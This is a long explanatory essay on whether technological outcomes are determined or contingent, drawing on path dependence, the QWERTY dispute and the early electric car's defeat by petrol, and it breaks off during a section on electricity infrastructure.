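# Technological Determinism and Contingency: The Electric Car, Nuclear Power and Supersonic Flight

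## What does it mean for a technology's path to be determined or contingent?

Around 1900, many Americans expected the electric car to become the standard motor vehicle. In the 1950s planners expected nuclear reactors to dominate electricity supply, and in the 1960s airlines and aircraft makers expected supersonic airliners, which cruise faster than sound, to take over long-distance flight. But petrol cars had largely displaced electric cars by the 1920s, and electric cars returned in large numbers only in the 2010s. Nuclear power supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity. The Anglo-French Concorde, the only supersonic airliner to have a long career, made its last flight in 2003 and has no successor in service.

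One common explanation is that people made choices that pushed aside workable machines, and that other choices would have saved them. This treats the outcome as contingent, meaning that a realistic change in earlier events or decisions would have produced a different one. The rival explanation is that batteries, construction costs and air resistance determined the outcome, whatever anyone chose. This fits technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path set mainly by physics, prior inventions and competition, and shapes society more than society shapes it. Calling an outcome contingent therefore means making a counterfactual claim, which is a claim about what would have happened if some earlier condition had been different.

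People usually use "determinist" as a criticism. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that his department at Cornell treated it as a straw man that no serious scholar defended. Part of the problem is that people use "determinism" for at least four claims, and the evidence for each is different.

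### Four claims under one word

The claim that a technology's path is determined can be about invention (someone will make it sooner or later), timing (they will make it at about a given date), adoption (it will come into wide use) or effects (it will change society in a set way). A person can accept one of these claims and deny another.

Anaesthesia looks like an invention that was bound to come, since surgical patients everywhere had reason to want it. Chemists first made ether in 1540, an anonymous note in a scientific journal described its anaesthetic properties in 1818, and a surgeon first operated with it in 1842. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001), a draft chapter on counterfactual history, that the discovery could have come a century earlier because it needed no new theory. Even in the 1840s, nobody knew how ether worked. So one can believe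 that surgeons were bound to find anaesthesia eventually and still deny that its date was fixed.

When a technology appears and whether it is adopted can depend on different things, as the history of interchangeable parts shows. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, points out that France and then England introduced the system independently, which suggests that its time had come. It failed to spread in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there was no guild tradition to hinder it.

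Heilbroner cites the Soviet Union as an example of a technology being adopted without set effects, since it ran factories much like those of the capitalist countries under a different political order. He also borrows an example about the typewriter, which engineers liked to credit with bringing women into offices. Japanese offices also employed women but hardly used typewriters.

In the last pairing, a technology's path is contingent but its effects are determined. The medievalist Lynn White argued in 1962 that the stirrup led to feudalism by changing how horsemen fought. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991), a historian's survey of the field, classes this as determinism. White's argument is determinist about the stirrup's effects, but it would hold equally well if the stirrup had reached Europe by luck.

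The dispute over the electric car, the nuclear reactor and the supersonic airliner is almost entirely about adoption, since engineers in several countries built all three. A technology's failure does not count against determinism. If no battery available in 1910 could have competed with a tank of petrol, then the electric car's defeat was determined, and the forecasts of its success were wrong.

### Heilbroner's grand avenue

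Heilbroner's essay is the classic modern defence of a determinist position, though it is more cautious than its reputation suggests. He began with Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. This led him to two questions, one about the order in which technologies arrive and the other about what they impose on their users.

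Heilbroner believed that technologies develop in a fixed order, along "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He argued that no society could reach the hydroelectric plant before it had mastered the steam-mill, or nuclear power before it had lived through the age of electricity. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, that technology seldom leaps ahead, and that experts can foresee its general direction. He admitted that this fell short of proof.

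His underlying reasons are stronger. An age can build only what its knowledge and workshops allow. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needed large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and even Watt and Boulton had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Other industries must also change to match, which takes capital, and capital accumulates slowly.

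This argument concerns preconditions. A country needs electricity before it can have nuclear power, but it doesn't follow that a country with electricity must build reactors. Heilbroner conceded this when he wrote that technology's "areas of application certainly reflect social influences". His remark that scientists would happily forecast technical capability twenty-five or fifty years ahead is limited in the same way, because it doesn't cover how widely a technology will be used. People who forecast a supersonic airliner were right that engineers could build one, but wrong about how many airlines would buy it.

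On social effects, he settled for what William James had called "soft determinism", in which technology fixes the kinds of workers and supervisors that production needs but leaves much of politics open. He suggested that the steam-mill creates a need for industrial managers, who may work for a capitalist or for a socialist state. He also thought the problem of technological determinism belonged to a particular epoch, when markets spread machines quickly and the means of public control were still rudimentary. His theory ought therefore to fit the early car market better than it fits reactors and supersonic airliners, which governments paid for and regulated from the start.

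### What simultaneous invention proves

Arguments for determinism rely heavily on simultaneous invention, and sociologists compiled lists of such cases in the 1920s and again in the 1960s. The argument is that if two people working independently produce the same device within a few years, neither was indispensable. The device would have appeared without either of them, so there would have been cheap steel, for example, without Bessemer.

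Mokyr grants this about Bessemer and denies that it makes steel inevitable. Inventors who work at the same time usually share a body of knowledge, and their coincidence shows only that the invention was likely given that knowledge. Write T for a technique and K for the knowledge behind it. Then

P(T) = P(T given K) × P(K) + P(T without K) × P(not K).

Suppose a technique is 95% likely to be invented if the necessary knowledge exists and 1% likely if it doesn't, and that the knowledge had a 10% chance of emerging. Inventors who have the knowledge will invent the technique repeatedly, in several cities at once, but its overall probability is still about 10%.

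Mokyr argues that the electromagnetic telegraph, for example, became close to inevitable after 1819, when the Danish physicist Hans Oersted brought a compass needle near a live wire and saw it swing to a right angle. Without Oersted's discovery, inventors might have developed telegraphs that worked by chemical reaction, which they kept trying to do until well into the 1840s. Without the battery there would have been no electric telegraph, and Europe might have gone on extending the French semaphore, a chain of signalling towers that at its peak had 530 stations and could send a signal from Paris to Toulon in twelve minutes. Chinese scholars had worked out subtle properties of magnetised needles by the eleventh century but never connected magnetism with electricity. Mokyr concludes that China, left alone, would probably not have invented the electric telegraph in historical times. This judgement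 rests on a single comparison, and Mokyr concedes that the question of what other civilisations would have invented may be unanswerable.

A technology can look nearly certain from ten years before and doubtful from two centuries before, and both judgements can be right. If it depends on a chain of ten discoveries, each 95% likely once the one before it has happened, the chance of getting all ten is about 60% at the start and 95% after the ninth. Mokyr thinks the rise of Western industry was improbable as seen from 1400 but no longer improbable as seen from 1800.

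He finds contingency at three levels: whether the knowledge emerges, whether anyone turns it into a technique, and whether people choose that technique over others. He expects that if history were rerun with the same knowledge, techniques would differ in detail but not in essence. The economist Matt Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He suspects that major technological paradigms would eventually appear in most replays of history, though their timing, sequence and details could vary greatly.

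The lists of simultaneous inventions have two further weaknesses. They leave out whatever nobody thought of, and for nearly three hundred years that included anaesthesia. They are also evidence only about invention and its timing, since people in several countries can invent something that hardly anyone buys.

### Systems, momentum and drift

Selection is the level that matters for the three cases, and the historian Thomas Hughes spent much of his career on it. His best-known comparison is between electricity supply in Chicago and London early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations and low costs. Greater London, as Hughes tells it, had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations, ten different frequencies and 24 distribution voltages, so a Londoner might use three different kinds of electricity to make toast, light an office and read at home.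 British physics was first-rate, and British engineers could buy American and German equipment. The difference came from Parliament, whose laws had since 1882 kept electricity companies within parish, vestry and county boundaries, because local governments could not regulate or take over a system that extended beyond their borders.

Hughes counts this as a refutation of determinism, and it is good evidence against determinism about adoption. His steamboat example is weaker. Robert Fulton's steamboats succeeded on the Hudson but did badly on the Mississippi, where shallow, broad-beamed boats with light high-pressure engines soon replaced them. This shows that no single design is best everywhere. But if natural conditions such as sandbars dictate the design, the outcome is still determined, even though it varies from place to place.

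Hughes did not think that people could redirect a technology whenever they liked. He called the resistance they meet technological momentum, which the essay *Momentum* explains through the airline industry. Airlines need aircraft, airports that suit them, crews who can fly and repair them, and rules for sharing the sky, and each of these shapes the others. As such a system grows, its early choices become habits and sunk costs, and a newcomer must fit in with what exists or replace it. The essay goes too far in claiming that a system tends to keep its direction indefinitely. Britain did eventually replace its patchwork of electricity systems with a national grid, after London's politics had delayed the change by some decades. Dafoe thinks Britain abandoned a preference once it became too expensive.

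In *Autonomous Technology*, Langdon Winner (1977) traced the older idea that technology has escaped human control. He distinguished several notions that critics of technology tend to blend, including determinism and what he called drift. As Dafoe summarises it, drift means that neither a fixed structure nor anyone's choice decides the future, and societies are subject to consequences that nobody intended. The idea is useful here because it challenges the assumption that somebody must have decided whatever physics did not settle. A technology can lose through an accumulation of small events that nobody meant to have that result, and such an outcome is contingent, though it would be odd to call it a choice.

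### The constructivists and the bicycle

The sharpest opposition to determinism came from sociologists. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, adopted a rule from the sociology of science that true and false beliefs should be explained by the same kinds of cause. A sociologist who looks for social reasons why some physicists accepted N-rays, which do not exist, should also look for social reasons why physicists accepted X-rays, rather than saying they did so because X-rays exist. Applied to machines, the rule means that a historian should explain for whom the winning design worked, and at what task, rather than saying it won because it worked better.

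Their example was the bicycle. In the late nineteenth century sporting cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men wanted different things from it, so makers built different machines. The air-filled tyre shows how the dispute ended. According to the lecture notes *The Social Construction*, Dunlop saw the tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and awkward to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. But it turned out to be faster, which won over the sporting cyclists, and after 1898 riders took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

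This account explains well how a design comes to seem natural, but it gives some support to both determinism and contingency. Social factors decided which group's wishes counted, but the tyre's speed, which won the argument, did not depend on them. The case also does not show that a different balance of groups would have left the world riding on solid tyres. Showing that would take a counterfactual argument, not just a detailed description of the negotiations.

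### Why close-up studies find choice

Dafoe's typology, which he published in 2015 and discussed again in the 80,000 Hours interview, orders many of these claims from mild to strong. The mildest, which he calls technological politics, is that people build their aims into things, as when the planners of Paris laid out straight boulevards so that cavalry could reach a riot. Momentum and unintended consequences come next. The strongest claims concern long-run patterns, such as the steady growth in civilisations' energy use, which seem to hold whatever particular people want.

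Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions follow their methods. Those who study workshops, meetings and letters find individuals making decisions and become constructivists, while those who study centuries find regularities and lean towards determinism. He argues that neither group is simply wrong, and compares them to researchers in an imaginary science of waves. Some show that wind makes ripples, and others throw stones into water and show that impacts make waves. Then an eccentric reports that, all over the world, the water stands highest when the Moon is overhead and lowest when it is on the horizon, but cannot explain how the Moon could pull on water. The wind and stone researchers would still be wrong to dismiss the tides, which they cannot see at the scale at which they work.

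The eccentric in the analogy also has to supply a mechanism. Dafoe's is competition: groups that adopt a useful technology eventually press the rest to follow or lose out. Claims about history are also harder to test than claims about tides, because anyone can measure the sea again tomorrow, but history has run only once and people later lose sight of the options that were dropped. Mokyr calls this hindsight bias and cites the electric car, which people dismiss as something that "never could have been" largely because it lost. Dafoe uses the same example to argue the other side. He suspects that most claims that a losing technology could have won are overstated, and that even heavy early investment in a different path would usually have ended with the technology that had the better costs and benefits.

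The three cases fit neither scale of study exactly, because they played out over decades among a handful of countries and firms. That is too long to explain through one boardroom's decisions and too short for the laws of macrohistory to apply.

### Four tests for the case histories

Four questions can be put to each case, and none of them is decisive alone.

If independent governments with different politics and the same physics converged on the same technology, politics probably did not decide the result. London and Chicago show the opposite pattern. The comparison is fair only between places with similar conditions, as the example of Fulton's boats shows, and only if the countries decided separately. Chinese artisans began making microscopes in the seventeenth century, but they did so soon after Jesuit travellers had brought European optics, so this convergence came from copying and is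 not evidence of what China would have done alone.

One test of contingency is whether a small change to past events would have led to a different result. Mokyr calls such changes "minimal rewrites". They should alter only what people at the time could have done differently, leaving physics and prices as they were. For the electric car, this allows a better-run network of charging stations in 1900 but rules out a lithium-ion battery.

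Popular histories tend to blame a technology's decline on a memorable event, such as an accident, a protest or a law. If orders had already collapsed before the event, it at most completed the decline. The exception is when firms cancelled projects because they saw a rule coming, and only records from the time can show whether they did.

One way to judge whether a technology's path was determined or contingent is to see whether the technology returned when conditions changed. If it came back soon after its batteries or materials improved, their earlier limits probably held it back, though earlier research funding might have brought the improvements sooner. If it stayed away after the obstacle was gone, the case is harder to interpret. There may have been a second obstacle all along, or its rival may by then have had so many users, suppliers and repair shops that being equally good was no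 longer enough.

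## How can an early lead decide which technology wins?

A technology with many users can beat an equally good rival when it becomes cheaper or more useful as more people adopt it, an effect economists call increasing returns. The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the counterexample of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as it spreads because good dam sites run out.

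Where returns do increase, the outcome can depend on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. Economists call this path dependence. In the extreme case, called lock-in, adopters keep choosing one technology because so many others already have, even if a rival might have served as well or better.

### Where increasing returns come from

One source is learning in production, since factories get better at making a thing by making it. The usual formula is Wright's law, after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who described the pattern in aircraft manufacture in 1936:

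cost = c0 · (x/x0)^(−b)

Here x is the number of units that producers have made so far, c0 is the unit cost at x0 units, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage saved at each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.322, the learning rate is 20%. If the thousandth unit costs $100, the 2,000th costs $80, the 4,000th $64 and the 1,024,000th about $11. A rival that learns equally fast but has made only a tenth as many units pays about twice as much per unit. If costs rise with experience, the learning rate is negative. The law describes a correlation, and part of it may exist because cheaper goods sell more.

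Scale is how much a firm makes at a time. A steelworks spreads the cost of its furnaces over every ton, so each ton costs less when the works is busy. A rich newcomer can match an established firm's scale by building a large factory, but it can gain experience only by making the units.

Shared infrastructure, such as railway track, has a similar effect. A new line gains from using its neighbours' gauge because trains can then run through. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces the most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, to a mining tramway near Newcastle where George Stephenson gained his early experience. Stephenson used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others. A rival team for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Over half the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's gauge, though many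 engineers think it too narrow. Spain has kept a different one because converting would cost about $5 billion. If the rival team had won the contract, much of the world's track would probably have a different gauge. That is a small and realistic change to the past, which makes the gauge an unusually clear case of contingency.

Trained users tie a market to a technology. People who have learnt one machine want the next to match it, and employers buy what trained people can already use. Expectations can influence the outcome even earlier. If buyers think one system will prevail, they choose it to avoid being stranded with the other, and so it prevails. Arthur noted that such a belief can be self-fulfilling even if it has very little basis.

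### Arthur's model

Arthur's model, published in its best-known form in 1989, shows how chance can decide which technology wins even when every buyer acts sensibly. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time, in an order that no observer can predict because it depends on small matters such as when each person's old machine wears out. Each buyer chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

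In the numerical version that Puffert reproduces, a buyer who favours A values it at 10 and B at 8 when neither has any users, and a buyer who favours B does the reverse. Each new adopter of a technology raises its value by 0.1 for everybody. At first buyers follow their own tastes, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random with each arrival. If A happens to get 21 ahead, its extra users are worth 2.1 to a buyer who favours B, which outweighs that buyer's preference of 2, so every buyer from then on takes A. If B gets 21 ahead, everyone takes B.

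The lead must eventually reach one of these two barriers. If each is about 20 buyers away, this takes about 400 purchases on average. In a market of a million, the first few hundred buyers would therefore determine what the rest bought. A later historian would find that the winner really was the better buy.

If B's supporters prefer it by only 1, while A's supporters still prefer A by 2, A needs a lead of about 10 to convert B's supporters, but B needs a lead of about 20 to convert A's. A's chance of winning is the lead B needs divided by the sum of the two leads, 20/(20 + 10), or two in three. A therefore loses one time in three, even though it is the better technology when everyone's preferences are added up.

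Merit counts for more if it brings extra supporters. An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, gives the formula for unequal numbers. If a share p of buyers favours A and q = 1 − p favours B, and if B locks in with a lead of m and A with a lead of n, then

chance that A wins = (1 − (q/p)^m) / (1 − (q/p)^(m+n)).

With both barriers at 20, A wins about 70% of the time if 51% of buyers favour it and about 98% of the time if 55% do. If increasing returns are weaker, so that each adopter adds only 0.02 to a technology's value, the barriers move out to 100 and a 51% majority gives A a 98% chance of winning. The better technology is therefore more likely to win but not certain to, and chance matters most when the rivals are close and each new user adds a lot of value.

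Arthur also worked out when lock-in should not occur. If returns diminish, whichever technology gets ahead becomes less attractive, and two competing technologies end up with equal shares whatever order adopters arrive in. If the gains from experience run out, both can survive. Cotton mills used two kinds of spinning machine until the 1920s, because the less efficient one could handle a wider range of cotton. Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market too, because their costs eventually rise with use.

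### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous claim of lock-in concerns the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) described how a Milwaukee printer named Christopher Sholes arrived at something close to the QWERTY layout by moving keys around until the type bars jammed less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. By the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals soon built typewriters without type bars. Some of these had a more sensible keyboard, with a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

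David thought QWERTY won because of touch-typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was taught from the outset on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices bought machines to suit the typists they could hire, which gave new typists more reason to learn QWERTY. Changing a keyboard was cheap and retraining typists was expensive, so makers adopted the layout typists already knew. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing. David called it the "wrong system", citing US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the layout that August Dvorak had patented in 1932 paid for itself within ten days.

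The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis criticized this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and again in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for the magazine Reason. In the Navy study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75% faster, against 28% for 18 typists who had further training on QWERTY. But the investigators compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with that of its last four. This averaging of the early tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was also the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a later investigator reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

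That investigator, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, which was considering whether the US government should switch to Dvorak keyboards. Ten typists who switched from QWERTY needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than matched typists who practised on QWERTY.

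Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case that QWERTY was not a costly mistake. The ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%, but Puffert, who reports that figure, still accepts that switching would not repay its cost. Liebowitz and Margolis are less convincing about how QWERTY won. They found that typists had won speed contests on other keyboards, which refutes the popular story that a single contest in 1888 settled the matter. But David's argument was about typing lessons. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that makers of rival machines could have offered lessons too but, as Puffert points out, gave no evidence that they did so when touch-typing was new. QWERTY may well owe its place to an early lead, even though typists lost little by it.

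Laboratory evidence also supports the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stuck with an inferior product and found none. But unlike typists considering a new keyboard, people in a laboratory have not spent months learning to use the old one.

### When is lock-in a mistake?

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), by Liebowitz and Margolis, distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when a country drives on the left. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, a better option was available and worth its cost, and people knew this or could have found it out, but they did not take it. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a market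 failure. They think it is rare, because anyone who sees a better option can profit by getting others to adopt it.

In one of Arthur's examples, all buyers are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to each of the first ten adopters and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Every buyer in turn takes A, although B would be worth more than A if each had more than about 30 adopters. An owner of B could match A's opening value by paying the first ten buyers 6 each and the next ten 3 each, 90 in all, after which B would need no subsidy. A hundred users would gain 1,750 in total from B, against 1,450 from A. If fifty buyers have already taken A, matching its value costs 260, so the owner has good reason to act early.

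This argument works only if somebody knows the figures, and with a new technology usually nobody does. Puffert replies that in the cases economists cite, people typically had poor foresight, so nobody could have corrected the error, but early events still shaped the outcome.

Video recorders are the best case for Liebowitz and Margolis, because Betamax lost despite a two-year head start. Sony began selling it in 1975, and the rival VHS format reached American shops in 1977. VHS could record for four hours when Betamax managed two, which mattered to people who wanted to tape a whole football game. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Increasing returns still played a part, since manufacturers and shops backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so.

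Britain's small coal wagons are the best case on the other side. The economic historian Peter Scott estimated that larger ones would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%, but the small wagons survived until the state took over both the railways and the mines after the Second World War. Collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law made the railways either carry them at set rates or compensate their owners, so whoever paid for the change would not have received all the savings. Puffert thinks this probably meets the test of a remediable error, though Scott did not work out what the necessary legal reforms would have cost.

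A technology's victory can be contingent even if nobody at the time could have spotted a mistake, so the absence of a market failure does not show that the outcome was inevitable.

### What data would show lock-in?

A technology can win most of the buyers through lock-in or because it is better, so a high market share is not evidence of lock-in. The most useful record would compare the rivals' cost and performance at the same levels of cumulative production. If the loser's ten-thousandth unit was as cheap and as good as the winner's, the winner's later advantage probably came from selling more. If the loser was worse at every level, the early lead explains much less.

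Losing technologies stop being developed early, so there is no record of how they would have performed with further investment. Liebowitz and Margolis use the term "hypothetical path dependence" for claims that nobody can prove or refute, such as the claim that a century of investment would have made electric cars better than petrol ones. The same lack of evidence weakens the economist Robin Cowan's argument that other reactor designs, given equal development, might have surpassed the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant and moderator.

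Comparing separate markets also helps, since they should diverge if chance decides. Railway gauges did diverge. North America had six in wide use by the 1870s, and Australia still has three. But the United States, Europe and Japan all chose VHS, which suggests that buyers everywhere wanted longer recordings. Records of individual purchases would be better evidence, because they could show whether people who disliked the leading technology began to buy it as its lead grew, while prices and quality stayed the same.

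Rival standards, such as gauges and keyboards, do nearly the same job at nearly the same cost, but rival machines can differ by much more. If each adopter adds 0.1 points to a machine's value, a buyer who prefers one machine by 50 points will choose it until the other is 500 users ahead.

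## Could the electric car have won in the early twentieth century?

American factories made 4,192 cars in 1900, of which 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on batteries and 936 on petrol. Steam and electric cars lost this early lead within two years. *Car Wars* (Rhodes, 2014), a history for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that when the trade journal Motor World printed the census figures in September 1902, its editors added that petrol cars had since overtaken both rivals. In 1904 a single firm, Olds, built more than 5,000 petrol cars, more than all the country's steam and electric cars together.

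The electric car's early position was also weaker than the census suggests. The Dutch historian Gijs Mom (1997), in *Das ,Scheitern‘ des frühen Elektromobils (1895-1925)*, found that most of the electric vehicles in the 1900 count were exports or taxicabs for one company. He estimated that private owners had about 700, which made electric cars as rare in America as in Europe. They were also expensive, and the economic historian James Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, gives average values of $1,822 for an electric car, $938 for a petrol car and $682 for a steamer.

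*The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History*, by the business historian David Kirsch, makes the best-known case that petrol's victory owed little to technical superiority. Nobody polled experts in 1900 about what would happen next, but Kirsch told Rhodes he thinks they would have predicted a breakthrough in batteries and said that petrol would never take more than 2% of the market. The magazine *Horseless Age* did survey doctors in 1901 and 1903. Most preferred steam, and some bought two cars, an electric one they could rely on in an emergency and a petrol one they could also use for weekend trips.

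Many people expected electric, petrol and steam cars to coexist, according to the IEEE History Center's *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars* (2025). Mom describes the usual division as electricity for the town, petrol for touring and racing, and steam for heavy loads. But in 1897 Thomas Edison told an interviewer that the horseless carriage would most likely burn petrol unless somebody discovered a better and cheaper storage battery, as the historian John Rae notes in *The Electric Vehicle Company*.

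### What a lead-acid battery could do

An electric car started at the turn of a switch, while a petrol car had to be cranked by hand and was noisy and gave off fumes. The electric car's weakness was its lead-acid battery, which took hours to recharge. Foreman-Peck reports that in the late 1890s a practical electric car needed recharging about every 16 miles.

A bigger battery helped less than one might think, because the car had to carry it. If the energy a car uses per mile is proportional to its total weight, then

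range = L × (battery weight / total weight),

where L is the range of an imaginary car that consists of nothing but battery. One of the first New York electric cabs weighed 2,900 pounds, including 1,250 pounds of battery, and could cover up to 25 miles on a charge, according to Christopher Klein, in *The forgotten history of New York’s first electric taxi fleet*. That puts L at 58 miles. Doubling the battery would have added only about ten miles to the cab's range.

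Lighter cars and better plates later raised L, but lead-acid chemistry limits how much energy a battery can store per kilogram. Eisler (2017), in *Materials research super batteries and the technopolitics of electric automobility*, puts the figure at 30 to 40 watt-hours even for recent batteries. Petrol holds about 12,000, so an engine that wasted seven-eighths of that would still have delivered about forty times as much energy as a battery of the same weight.

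Record-breaking electric cars did much better than ordinary ones. A Belgian, Camille Jenatzy, drove one past 100 kilometres an hour before any petrol car did, and in 1901 a French Kriéger electric car travelled 307 kilometres on one charge. Mom points out that the long runs required very low speeds and unrealistically heavy batteries, and that no electric car could be fast and go far on the same trip.

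Batteries also wore out. Cobbles cracked the lead plates, and an owner had to replace the battery at least every other year. Standing idle also shortened a lead-acid battery's life, because a crust of lead sulphate formed. Foreman-Peck reproduces a British engineer's estimates for 1900, in which a two-seat electric car cost about 80% more to run than a small petrol car, even without counting the electric car's depreciation.

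### The Electric Vehicle Company

A taxi firm could avoid some of these problems, since its cabs stayed in town and its own mechanics looked after the batteries. Henry Morris and Pedro Salom, two inventors from Philadelphia, put a dozen electric cabs on the streets of New York in March 1897 and leased them by the month or by the ride. They fitted out a former skating rink on Broadway with lifts and an overhead crane, which could exchange a spent battery for a fresh one in three minutes, so the cabs did not lose hours to charging. In June 1897 eleven cabs carried 1,580 passengers over 4,603 miles, only about 14 miles a day for each cab, according to R. A. Fliess's 1901 trade-journal article *The New Station of the New York Electric Vehicle Transportation Company*.

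The head of a battery manufacturer bought the firm, renamed it the Electric Vehicle Company and sold it at a profit to a syndicate led by William Whitney, who had made money from New York's streetcars. In 1899 Whitney's group combined it with the car-making side of the Pope bicycle company and planned cab fleets in every large American city. There was talk of 8,000 cabs, and at one point of 15,000. Rae says the company built about 2,000, and Mom thinks about 850 went into service.

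The company's finances were a bigger problem than its cabs. It paid an 8% dividend out of capital in 1899, borrowed from a trust company that the same syndicate controlled, and had issued over $20 million of securities by 1902. Newspapers called it the "Lead Cab Trust". Whitney's group had also bought George Selden's patent on the petrol car. Selden had applied for it in 1879 without ever building such a car. From 1903 most petrol car makers paid a royalty on the patent, and the company, which had set out to monopolise electric cars, came to depend on this income. It defaulted in 1907.

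Kirsch thinks people unfairly blamed electric technology for this failure, which put investors off electric vehicles for years. He thinks the company chose the wrong business model, selling rides from a central garage when customers wanted to own cars. If he is right, a change as small as having honest and patient owners might have produced a different result, which would make the outcome contingent.

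Mom's comparison with Europe makes this less likely. A London electric cab company began in 1898 and stopped trading the next year, and the largest horse-cab firm in Paris also tried electric cabs and failed. These companies had different owners but similar batteries. Mom found that in both cities the battery plates could not withstand the paving and constant use, and solid rubber tyres made the cabs too expensive to run. He also blames the Americans for neglecting maintenance, but suspects that the battery would have ended the cab service anyway. However, the New York fleet survived longer than the rest, which he takes as a sign that lighter use was possible.

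Electric cabs worked better a decade later. With stronger batteries, specialist mechanics and strict routines, an Amsterdam firm ran about 80 of them from 1909 to 1926. Berlin had a larger fleet. Hamburg and Bremen banned petrol cabs. The electric cab was a workable idea in 1899, but the batteries weren't ready, and by the time they were, the petrol cab had arrived. In 1907 a New York businessman, Harry Allen, imported 65 petrol cabs from France, and within a year he had 700.

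### Why private buyers chose petrol

Early motorists were rich, and many wanted driving to be a sport. Mom describes the petrol car as an "adventure machine" that took over the bicycle's appeal, which lay in speed, trips into the country and the pleasure of doing one's own repairs. The Englishman T. G. Chambers wrote in 1907 that there was "not much sport in driving an electric carriage", which he found too simple to be exciting, and for drivers like him its reliability was a drawback.

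Buyers' tastes alone would have left electric cars with the town market. Early petrol engines ran well only within a narrow range of speeds, which made the cars awkward in traffic, and engineers took until about 1907 to fix this. After that, petrol cars could do both town driving and touring, while electric cars could do only town driving. A family that could afford two cars might still own one of each, but most families could hardly afford one. They bought the car that could do both, so the expected division of the market by use broke down.

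Henry Ford's Model T, which went on sale in 1908 for about $850 and cost $600 by 1912, made the gasoline car a still easier choice. Electric car makers kept selling small numbers of cars to wealthy customers. Detroit Electric, the most successful of them, built 13,000 cars between 1907 and 1939.

Edison's battery may have done the electric car some harm. In 1901 he announced that he was close to a much better battery, made of nickel and iron instead of lead. After a false start in 1903, it reached the market in 1909, somewhat better than lead batteries but more expensive. Kirsch argues that many would-be buyers of electric cars waited for it and then bought petrol cars or nothing. According to Mansfield, a historian who heard him lecture, Kirsch also calls the idea that batteries were the main obstacle a "better battery bugaboo". These claims are hard to reconcile, because people who put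 off buying an electric car until the battery improved must have thought the existing one was not good enough.

The electric starter came too late to explain the electric car's decline, though popular histories often say it killed the electric car by abolishing the hand crank. Cadillac introduced the starter in 1912, when electric cars had already lost nearly all their market share, and Mom notes that the Model T had none until 1919. He thinks the starter hurt only the most luxurious electric town cars. It was, however, an example of what he calls the "Pluto effect", in which makers of a threatened technology copy the attractive features of its rival. Petrol car makers took the starter, the closed body and a stronger kind of tyre from electric and hybrid vehicles.

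The other explanation is that men rejected the electric car because of its image as a "woman's car". That image looks like a consequence of the electric car's decline, though it may have hastened the decline. A New York Times reporter used the phrase in 1909, according to Quartz's *Early 1900s EVs were marketed to women*, and Henry Ford's wife, Clara, drove a Detroit Electric. But Josef Taalbi (2025), in *On the gendering of the early American electric car*, found that early advertisements addressed businessmen and family men. Makers turned to women once petrol cars were taking over. In the 1910s, 77% of electric car advertisements appealed directly to women, according to Taalbi's article *Electric cars were once marketed as ‘women’s cars’*, on the site johansen.se. According to Mom, women remained a small minority of electric car drivers and owners.

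### Would an earlier grid have changed the result?

The strongest quantitative case for the electric car comes from Taalbi and another economic historian, Hana Nielsen. In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (2021), they assembled data on more than 36,000 passenger car models made in the United States between 1895 and 1942. They matched each model to conditions where its maker was based, including roads, petrol supply and electricity generation, then estimated how these conditions and the cars' features affected a maker's choice between electricity and petrol.

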